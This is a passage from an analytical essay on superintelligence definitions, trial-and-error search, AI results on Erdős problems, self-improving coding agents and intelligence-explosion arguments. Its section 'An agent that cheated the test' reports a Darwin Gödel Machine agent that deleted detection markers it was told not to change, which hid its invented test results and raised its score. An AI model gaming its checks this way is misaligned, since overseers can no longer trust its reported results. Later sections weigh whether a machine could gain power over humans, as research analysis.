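| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős suspected that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

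Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so luck is a poor explanation for those results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra's six solutions to problem 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments, as do its four solutions to problem 126. The number of attempts mattered more for problems 548 and 571, where a single attempt would probably have failed.

But each attempt also involved a lot of trial and error. Astra spent between 5 and 84 hours on each successful attempt, and it could run calculations and try out Lean proofs during that time. The number of attempts therefore depends on whether we count only the whole attempt or also each idea Astra tried and discarded within it.

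Epoch AI's attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, so about 98 per cent of the money went on failures. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate a lower cost of roughly $10,000 per solution from the benchmark's $300 limit and 3 per cent success rate.

### What the failures show

Epoch AI ran Astra two to five times, about three on average, on 56 of the 63 problems that it never solved. Three failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve a problem, because with a one-in-three chance per attempt it would still fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time. Astra solved two other problems in exactly one of three attempts, so perhaps one of the unsolved problems is also one that it would solve about a third of the time.

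Problems that Astra has a very small chance of solving could be much more common. If it had a 2 per cent chance per attempt, it would fail three times in a row 94 per cent of the time, so three attempts can hardly distinguish such a problem from one that Astra could never solve.

Whether an attempt fails also depends on the budget and on Lean. In an earlier case, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result the proof relied on. A model can therefore find the right argument but use up its budget before it finishes the formal proof. However, Astra's failed attempts in the benchmark run exceeded the official limit, at $545 to $572 each, because Epoch AI did not yet know the model's price. This makes them slightly stronger evidence of failure than the limit suggests.

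Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, including 12 that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's attempts. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra's failures were good evidence that it could not reliably solve these problems under Epoch AI's conditions, but they did not show that no AI could solve them.

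Successes are also hard to interpret without a count of the failures. In August, OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra in mathematics and computer science. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, but that the company had not disclosed how many there were or what they cost. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be evidence of an excellent proposer, while ten from 100,000 would suggest that the number of attempts mattered much more, although the proofs would be just as correct.

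### The need for a reliable tester

All these methods depend on a reliable way to recognise success that takes little computation. Brown and colleagues showed that without one, a system can produce right answers but fail to pick them out. The model Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test when it made 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4 per cent when it made 10,000.

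The researchers then tried to select the right answers without an answer key, by majority vote or with another model that scored the solutions. Even with the method that gained most, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the success rate only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Majority voting cannot pick out a right answer that appears once among thousands of wrong ones, and the scoring model was not reliable enough to do so either.

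Automatic tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that was supposed to be correct. A search can exploit a test that accepts wrong solutions, and Oved and colleagues had to remove solutions that took advantage of the scoring.

Lean is much harder to fool. Epoch AI's checker also requires the final theorem to match the original statement exactly, which prevents a model from proving something easier instead. But someone has to write that statement, and a mathematician still has to confirm that it matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

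The same limit applies to training. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as fundamentally restricted to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

However, a system doesn't need reliable feedback on every step. Chess has a definite result only at the end of a game, but AlphaZero learned from those results to judge positions in the middle of a game. A similar approach might work in other fields where clear results come quickly and often.

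But a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also have to surpass people in fields where results are slow or hard to judge. A system could draft a thousand constitutions in an afternoon, but finding out which would keep a country peaceful might take a century. Human experts have no reliable way to test constitutions either, so a system could surpass them without one. It would have to do so mainly through better judgement, because more drafts would help little if it could not tell which were good.

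Even in mathematics, a proof checker can check only part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. Lean can check the proof once someone has found the statement, but it can't help decide which statements are worth proving.

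## AI systems that improve themselves by trial and error

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, but a system can also search for a better version of its own code. Testing a new version is then harder than checking a proof in Lean, because the test has to predict how well that version will handle problems it has not yet been given.

People use "self-improvement" for other things too. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists systems that revise their own answers and models that train on data they produced, as well as agents that rewrite their own code. Changes to code are the easiest to examine, because anyone can compare the old and new versions line by line.

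### Proving that a change will help

In theory, a self-changing system could avoid harmful changes altogether. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its goal and whatever its makers know about the environment. It looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making this rewrite now leads to more expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

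A machine that doesn't change its code keeps searching and may find something better later. A proof that it should switch now therefore also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck in a local optimum, at least relative to its axioms and resources.

The Gödel machine still relies on trial and error, but it tries out proofs instead of changes. Its searcher uses an extension of Levin's universal search to run one proof-writing program after another until one succeeds. Failed attempts take time but don't alter the rest of the machine.

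Very few useful changes can be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine that made only changes it could prove useful would have to ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also have to ignore those it couldn't prove in time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a program that writes code. Such a tool may help one language model and hinder another, and nobody can work out from axioms which it will do.

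### Testing the change instead

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, consists of coding agents, each of which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. It starts with one simple agent and an archive that contains only that agent, and then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement.
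3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

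1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

where the score runs from 0 to 1. An agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth, if neither has any children. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. The rule favors good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

Over 80 rounds, the system's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software. The best open-source agent designed by people solved 51 per cent of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, the system's score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

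The language model never changed, so all the gains came from the code around it, such as a tool that edits a few lines instead of replacing a whole file. Some of the new code, itself found by trial and error, added more trial and error by having the agent attempt a task several times and another model choose the best attempt.

Some of these changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the search, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent. But the agent developed on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent, which is much weaker evidence of a general improvement.

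### What made the difference

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These Polyglot scores come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14 per cent.

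The second row shows how much the system gained from getting better at changing itself. When the original agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so about two thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not depend on better self-modification. The archive seems to have mattered more, since the version that kept only its latest working agent gained just three points.

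Keeping weaker agents helped because improvement wasn't steady. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A search that rejected every drop in score would have discarded them and lost the line that led to the best agent.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions in the second and fourth rows cost about $10,000 each. Some of the full system's lead might disappear if every version had the same budget, as happened when Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling.

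This was also far from brute force. Eighty random changes to a program would probably all have broken it or done nothing, whereas 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code. The system got that far in so few trials because a language model proposed the changes. But that model stayed fixed, which limited how far the system could go.

### An agent that cheated the test

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run when working on long tasks. The agent's code labelled every real use of a tool with special markers, and the model tended to copy these markers into its own text when it invented a result. The scoring program looked for the copied markers.

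One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, including detecting and removing invented results. After only two modifications, another scored the full 2 points by deleting the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. The model then had no markers to copy, so the scoring program found no invented results.

The researchers noticed the cheating by examining the code, but ranking by score alone would have placed the cheating agent above the honest one. They had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, because cheating was more common when the agents could see them. A Gödel machine would have a similar problem if its makers described the goal badly, since it could prove that a useless change scored well.

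### Later versions

Several later systems try to choose better parents or to change more of themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that, under certain assumptions, knowing the descendants' performance perfectly would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine. Real systems can only estimate it from the descendants they have already tested.

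Live-SWE-Agent, also from 2025, changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It can use an improvement without waiting for a whole round of tests.

*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses a more basic limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine: people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve, and the agents can't edit it. Getting better at coding therefore makes an agent better at carrying out improvements, but not necessarily at choosing them. Hyperagents can also rewrite that procedure and work on tasks other than coding. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits such systems with gains in more than one field.

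### When the loop speeds up

Improving repeatedly is not the same as improving faster and faster. Suppose each trial change has a probability p of success at first. Every success makes the system better at proposing changes, which multiplies its chance by 1 + a. But the easy improvements get used up, so every success also divides the chance by 1 + d. After n successes, the next one takes on average

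(1/p) × ((1 + d) / (1 + a))^n

trials. If p is 1 per cent, the first success takes 100 trials. These invented figures show what happens if a is 10 per cent:

| Growth in difficulty (d) | Trials for the next success after 50 successes | Total trials for the first 50 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 15% | 920 | 18,100 |

The loop speeds up if a is greater than d and slows down if a is smaller. A small difference matters a lot because it compounds with every success. The two kinds of loop are hard to tell apart at the start, since the second success takes about 95 trials in the first row and 105 in the last.

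The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence that *a* is above zero. When the agents improved themselves, 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every change. But an agent that still works is not necessarily better than its parent, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept producing gains.

Even a loop that speeds up reaches a limit, because no change can have more than a 100 per cent chance of success. In the first row, the system reaches 100 per cent after 99 successes and about 2,200 trials. After that, every trial succeeds, and the system can improve faster only if the trials get quicker or the improvements get bigger. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours per round, so it could not have made more than 80 improvements in its two-week run, however good its proposals were.

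*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly argues that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each loop takes rapidly shrinks towards zero. The paper adds that growth can be faster than exponential without the loop time shrinking this way, so ruling out growth to infinity would not rule out a very fast explosion.

### Arguments about an intelligence explosion

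In his 2010 paper, Chalmers gave trial and error a more direct role in an intelligence explosion than Good had. He calls a method of producing AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Unlike having children, artificial evolution is probably extendible. If it ever produced a machine as intelligent as a person, researchers could probably get a more intelligent one by improving the algorithm or running it for longer. Good's explosion could then follow, as long as each gain in intelligence brought at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI.

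An evolutionary search is easy to extend, but the extra trials may achieve very little, as with the last 999,000 tomato plants. Chalmers considered diminishing returns and answered that fairly small differences between human designers already make a big difference to what they design. His example was Turing, who helped invent the computer, while most people invent nothing comparable. This is a good reason to think *a* could be large, but ability isn't the only thing that matters. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s but never managed to build it.

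In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains from mental work spent improving itself. As evidence, he used human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains grew greatly over a few million years while natural selection became no more effective. If each gain in intelligence had been vastly harder to find than the last, this progress should have slowed almost to nothing. He took the continued growth as evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least between other apes and humans. This fits well with Worden's estimate that at most a few per cent of the human brain's design is new.

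But selection may have produced intelligence more easily because intelligence became more useful. Once people had language and could learn from one another, a slightly better brain may have helped much more than before, just as a slight ability to use citrate was more useful in the 2016 experiment. Human evolution may also have been unusually lucky, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out. Human evolution also provides no direct evidence about how hard it would be to far exceed human intelligence.

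Other writers doubt that self-improvement is anything new. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, who separates cognitive ability from the wider ability to achieve goals, argues that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. No single mind has this ability, because making a modern tool takes a whole economy of people and machines. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), the writer and computer scientist Ramez Naam points to Intel, where thousands of engineers use the company's chips to design its next chips, which has led to rapid progress but no explosion. He also argues that making a mind twice as intelligent may be much more than twice as hard, which in the formula would mean that d is greater than a.

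CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, shows that this disagreement continues. Some participants thought a dramatic acceleration was possible, while others considered AI in research an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Yudkowsky replies to this kind of argument that the engineers' brains stayed the same. Faster chips helped with the calculations, but people still thought at their usual speed. If the engineers had run on the chips they designed, each new chip would also have made them think faster. Intel does differ in this way from an AI that does its own research, but the difference doesn't fully answer Vinding, because an AI would still depend on factories, power stations and experiments that don't speed up just because it thinks faster. The past shows that a feedback loop alone isn't enough for an explosion, but we can't tell from it how strong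 a loop with better thinkers would be.

### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. Its main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model with the same abilities takes half as much computing power to train.

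For growth to accelerate, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency has to raise the pace of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. If the pace rises by exactly 1 per cent, the growth rate stays the same, because the improvements grow just as fast as the efficiency they add to. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the pace rises by well below 1 per cent, so steady progress has required more and more research. This supports Naam's and Vinding's account of the past.

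AI adds a second effect, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help to find even better ones. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by 0.4 per cent directly and by another 0.3 per cent through more capable AI. The total is 0.7 per cent, so growth slows. If the second effect were 0.8 per cent, the total would be 1.2 per cent and growth would speed up.

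Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that one more point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

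The 15 per cent threshold is calculated from two growth rates and a measure of capability. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent on their scale, and they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The threshold is then 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Other estimates they cite would change the result. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the estimated 9 per cent would exceed it. If research effort grew faster than they assume, the threshold would rise. There is some reason to expect this, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

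The conclusion is therefore a reasonable best guess, but not a secure one. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A machine that can design better machines also wouldn't be enough to support Good's forecast, because progress could still slow as improvements became harder to find.

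Companies have better data than outside researchers, but what they publish is difficult to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it collaborates on large parts of a task under close direction. Over 90 per cent of the work was at these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

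Anthropic built this index from its own internal records, so outsiders can't easily check it. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed this way. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with a large rise in the index.

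Other measures give very different results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic estimate of about four times for its own staff. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But METR warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people are poor at estimating such effects, and more code isn't necessarily more progress. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could accelerate a lot before AI does all of it.

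### What could hold the loop back

A self-improvement loop can go only as fast as its slowest necessary step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. If two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the easy parts run out.

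Experiments could be another bottleneck, because AI research already involves a lot of trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and only 10 per cent on the final training of its models. A better AI researcher might need fewer experiments, but it would still need computers to run the rest. Higher revenue from better AI could pay for more computers, although building data centres takes much longer than changing a program.

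The loop may also improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. A system could therefore keep getting better at speeding up its own code, which is easy to test, without improving nearly as quickly at drafting constitutions.

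## How the choice of definition changes claims about superintelligence

A system that became a brilliant programmer but stayed poor at drafting constitutions would be superintelligent under some definitions and not others. Having several definitions does little harm if everyone in a discussion uses the same one, but it causes problems when someone argues for a claim using one definition and then draws conclusions that need another.

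### One word with two meanings

Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), discusses the claim that intelligence is humans' only advantage over lions. He takes "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability and replies that a clever head without arms or legs would not escape from a lion. People also needed hands, speech and a culture that passes on tools. If "intelligence" instead means the ability to achieve goals, it already includes the benefit of hands and tools, so the claim is true but barely informative.

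Vinding insists on keeping these two meanings apart. An argument that switches between them commits the fallacy of equivocation, as in this example:

1. Humans have power over other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. This machine is more intelligent than any human.
3. So this machine could gain power over humans.

Line 1 is most plausible if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals using everything people have, including tools and each other's help. But the evidence for line 2 would probably be that the machine does better than people at intellectual tasks, which shows only the cognitive ability of one mind. The machine might still have no money, factories or allies, so line 3 doesn't follow.

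A repaired version keeps to one meaning:

1. A system could gain power over humans if it could achieve its goals against their combined opposition, with the resources it could actually obtain.
2. This machine could do that.
3. So this machine could gain power over humans.

The conclusion now follows, but line 2 is much harder to support. Besides high test scores, we need evidence of what the machine could obtain and how quickly it could act. If the machine relies on trial and error, we also need to know how many trials it could run before people stopped it.

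Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the mistake of counting wealth as intelligence because, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, an agent brings only its reasoning to each new environment. But for the same reason, a high score doesn't show how much an agent could achieve in the real world.

Vinding accepts that the brain is necessary for nearly everything people do, but denies that it is sufficient. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a useful single number that depends on many things. He may underrate the brain, since people invented most of their tools and a chimpanzee in a well-equipped workshop would not build a radio. That disagreement is about how much the brain contributes, which a definition of intelligence cannot settle.

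### Does superintelligence exist, or is it near?

An earlier example described a system that outperforms every human expert but needs an enormous number of trials. Suppose it tests a trillion candidates for each answer, which takes a day and costs $1 million. Such a wasteful system makes it easier to see which claims depend on the definition.

Under a results-only definition, superintelligence exists as soon as someone builds the searcher. If the definition also caps the cost at $1,000 per answer, the searcher qualifies only once its cost has fallen a thousandfold, which would take about ten years if the cost halved every year. Under a process-based definition, the searcher might not count even if its answers were free. Two people could therefore agree on every technical forecast and still disagree by a decade about when superintelligence will arrive.

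A definition of intelligence that ignored computing resources would give strange dates for the arrival of superintelligence. Levin's universal search, published in 1973, could solve a vast range of problems with unlimited time, but nobody thinks it brought superintelligence close. Legg and Hutter could avoid this problem by judging only what real machines achieve. A forecast of superintelligence would then be partly a forecast of how much computing power people will have, even under a definition that counts only results.

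### Could it outthink all opposition?

To outthink an opponent, a system has to find a better plan in time to use it. The wasteful searcher, which takes a day per answer, could win a game of chess by post, but it would run out of time before its first move if each side had five minutes for the whole game. It might be fast enough to outthink a government that takes weeks to make a decision, but it would be far too slow against software that blocks an intruder within seconds.

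The claim is also about all opposition together, while most definitions of superintelligence compare a system with one person at a time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Bostrom's separate term for the higher standard, "strong superintelligence", which means vastly exceeding humanity's combined intellectual ability. With $1 billion a year, the wasteful searcher could produce 1,000 answers, or fewer than three a day. Its opponents could have millions of people working at once with their own computers. It might still win if a few excellent plans were enough, but being better than any individual doesn't guarantee that it would.

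### Could it skip slow experiments?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body ages just by reading the existing research and thinking about it. Scientists need new data, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Simulations are faster only because they leave something out, so scientists still have to check them against the real process at its normal speed.

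Kelly accepts that AI can speed up science, partly by using simulations to pick the most promising ideas. This concession may matter more than he suggests. Suppose people would have to try four drugs, one after another, to find one that works, and each takes two years of planning and eight years of trials on patients. The search would take 40 years. Instant planning would only cut this to 32 years, which supports Kelly. But a system that planned instantly and also chose the right drug first would need only eight years.

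Thinking about old data can also reveal something new. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin still had to look for it, but they only had to search a small part of the sky, and they found Neptune close to the predicted position on the first night.

The wasteful searcher benefits from this only if it can test most of its candidates in an accurate model. A trillion candidates would be useless if it had to try them on patients. The claim about experiments therefore applies only to a system that learns a lot from each real trial, which is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than to one that counts only eventual results. Even a very intelligent system would still need to run some experiments. If two theories fit all existing observations, it could design an experiment to decide between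 them, but it couldn't know the result without running it.

### Would it be dangerous?

A system can be dangerous without being intelligent, so calling it unintelligent does not make it less dangerous. The key-testing program endangers anyone whose key is short enough for it to find. Natural selection endangers everyone, because bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics through random mutations. A large study in *The Lancet* (2022) estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

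Conversely, a system that took a century to answer each question could be superintelligent under a results-only definition and still do no harm for a long time. The danger depends on what a system can do with its budget, what it is trying to do, and who controls it. At $1 million per answer, the wasteful searcher might be a serious weapon for a government but useless to an ordinary thief. If the price fell to $10, the thief could use it too. That drop would greatly change the danger, but not how the searcher is classified under either a results-only definition or one based on process.

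A system that uses only brute force is therefore not necessarily safe. But one that proposes better candidates is more concerning, because it can reach harmful results with fewer trials.

### Definitions that people can check

Forecasters and campaigners need a definition before philosophers have agreed on one. The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, uses a more demanding definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

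| Definition | Main requirements | Limits on trials or time |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a Turing Test, solve language puzzles and school mathematics, learn a video game | Under 100 hours of play |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass a two-hour Turing Test, assemble a model car, answer exam questions, write programs | One submitted answer per programming problem |
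| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Any deadlines that come with the work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | Match a well-educated adult in ten cognitive abilities | Speed is one of the ten |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None |

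The Metaculus criteria restrict trial and error most directly. The video game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which random play almost never scores, so 100 hours is far too short to solve it that way. The programming condition doesn't allow a system to be scored on the best of many answers, but like the ARC tests, it doesn't limit how many candidates the system tries internally.

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities a tenth of the total score. A system that worked extremely slowly but matched an adult in the other nine abilities could therefore still score up to 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues object to systems that use one ability to hide the lack of another, for example by keeping an enormous amount of text in working memory because they can't form long-term memories. This is partly an objection to wasted computing, although the score doesn't measure how much computing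 a system uses.

The wasteful searcher clearly meets the Statement's description. It makes sense for a ban to cover such a system, because one that is too expensive to run today may be cheap in ten years. The Institute's definition of AGI is harder to apply, because a system that takes a day per answer is fast enough for a historian's work but too slow for an air traffic controller's.

Tests of achievement can also reward luck. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes a test by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. A gambler who makes fair bets until he has $1 million or nothing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. If ten copies of a program gambled independently in this way, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The test therefore needs to require repeated success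 and count the copies that failed.

### "Super intelligence" as an official term

The US government now uses the term in a sense largely unrelated to these definitions. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. A 2020 law defines the old term as, roughly, a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set, so the new term seems to include even an ordinary spam filter.

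The same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord at length, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers analyse it, but neither mentions a definition of superintelligence. The commitments don't seem to need one, because they apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models". A company can arrange an audit without first deciding whether its model is superintelligent or uses brute force.

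The order also gave Trump's science and technology adviser until late November to propose a legal definition. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* (2026) notes that only Congress could adopt it. In November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that a binding rule could face a legal challenge on free-speech grounds. Under this usage, the claim that superintelligence already exists is true but gives no information about what any system can do.

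### Should people stop using the word?

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the venture firm Pebblebed, argues for using computational hardness instead of intelligence. For many problems, a computer can check an answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly. One example is choosing items for a bag so that their total value reaches a target without exceeding a weight limit. Computer scientists strongly suspect, but have not proved, that some of these problems have no fast method. If so, no machine could solve them all efficiently, however intelligent. Adams suggests using problems like these to confine AI, much as cryptography uses them to keep out attackers.

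This corrects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system can do anything, but hardness describes whole classes of problems, and individual cases can be much easier. For example, one of Adams's hard problems is finding the shortest route through a set of points, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points. An attacker can also avoid a hard problem by stealing the key or tricking its owner.

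Adams also overstates his case in saying that no mathematical concept of intelligence lets anyone prove theorems about it. Legg and Hutter's formula does, and Leike and Hutter used such theorems to show the formula's weaknesses. His complaint is fairer if he means that the formula doesn't capture everything people mean by "intelligence". Hardness can't simply replace the concept of intelligence either, because hardness is a property of problems, and people also want to compare the systems that solve them.

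Chilson and Schwitzgebel would keep the word "intelligence" but stop ranking all systems on one scale. They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which can be superhuman at some tasks and make errors on others that few people would make. On this view, neither one foolish mistake nor an excellent IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence. Trial and error makes this unevenness likely because it works much better where tests are quick and reliable.

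They also object that any overall score depends on arbitrary weights. Suppose an AI scores 10 in mathematics and 2 in dealing with people, while a person scores 6 in both. With equal weights, they tie at 6. If mathematics counts for 60 per cent, the AI scores 6.8 and wins, but if it counts for 40 per cent, the AI scores 5.2 and loses. A system that beat the person in both areas would win under any weights. The objection is therefore strong against precise scores but weaker against Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to be far better in virtually all domains. People would still have to agree on which domains matter.

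Kelly uses similar reasoning to conclude that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He points out that a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. This shows that different minds are good at different things, but it doesn't rule out a mind that is better than ours at everything people care about.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of criticism in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that more of it doesn't always bring more power. But they reply that humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans. This is a good reason to keep "intelligence" as a loose term, much as people can call one athlete better than another without a formula for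 athletic ability. It doesn't tell us whether a system that searches wastefully would be that far ahead of humans.

*Defining Intelligence* proposes a single definition of intelligence for people and machines, based on the maximal capacity to complete novel goals successfully through perceptual and cognitive processes in people or computational processes in machines. A trial-and-error system that handled new goals well could qualify as intelligent, since running many trials is a computational process.

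Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that any definition of intelligence can be neutral. They argue that calling something intelligent, like calling someone healthy, partly describes it and partly expresses approval. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its performance at "economically valuable work", which gives no weight to unpaid work such as caring for a relative. People's values can also reasonably affect which of a system's resources they count, though not how many trials it needs. A definition that ignores electricity suits someone who wants a cure however much power it takes, but not someone who lives next to the power station.

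### What remains without the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers suggests a way to tell when people are disagreeing only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and look for a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they can't find one, the dispute was only verbal.

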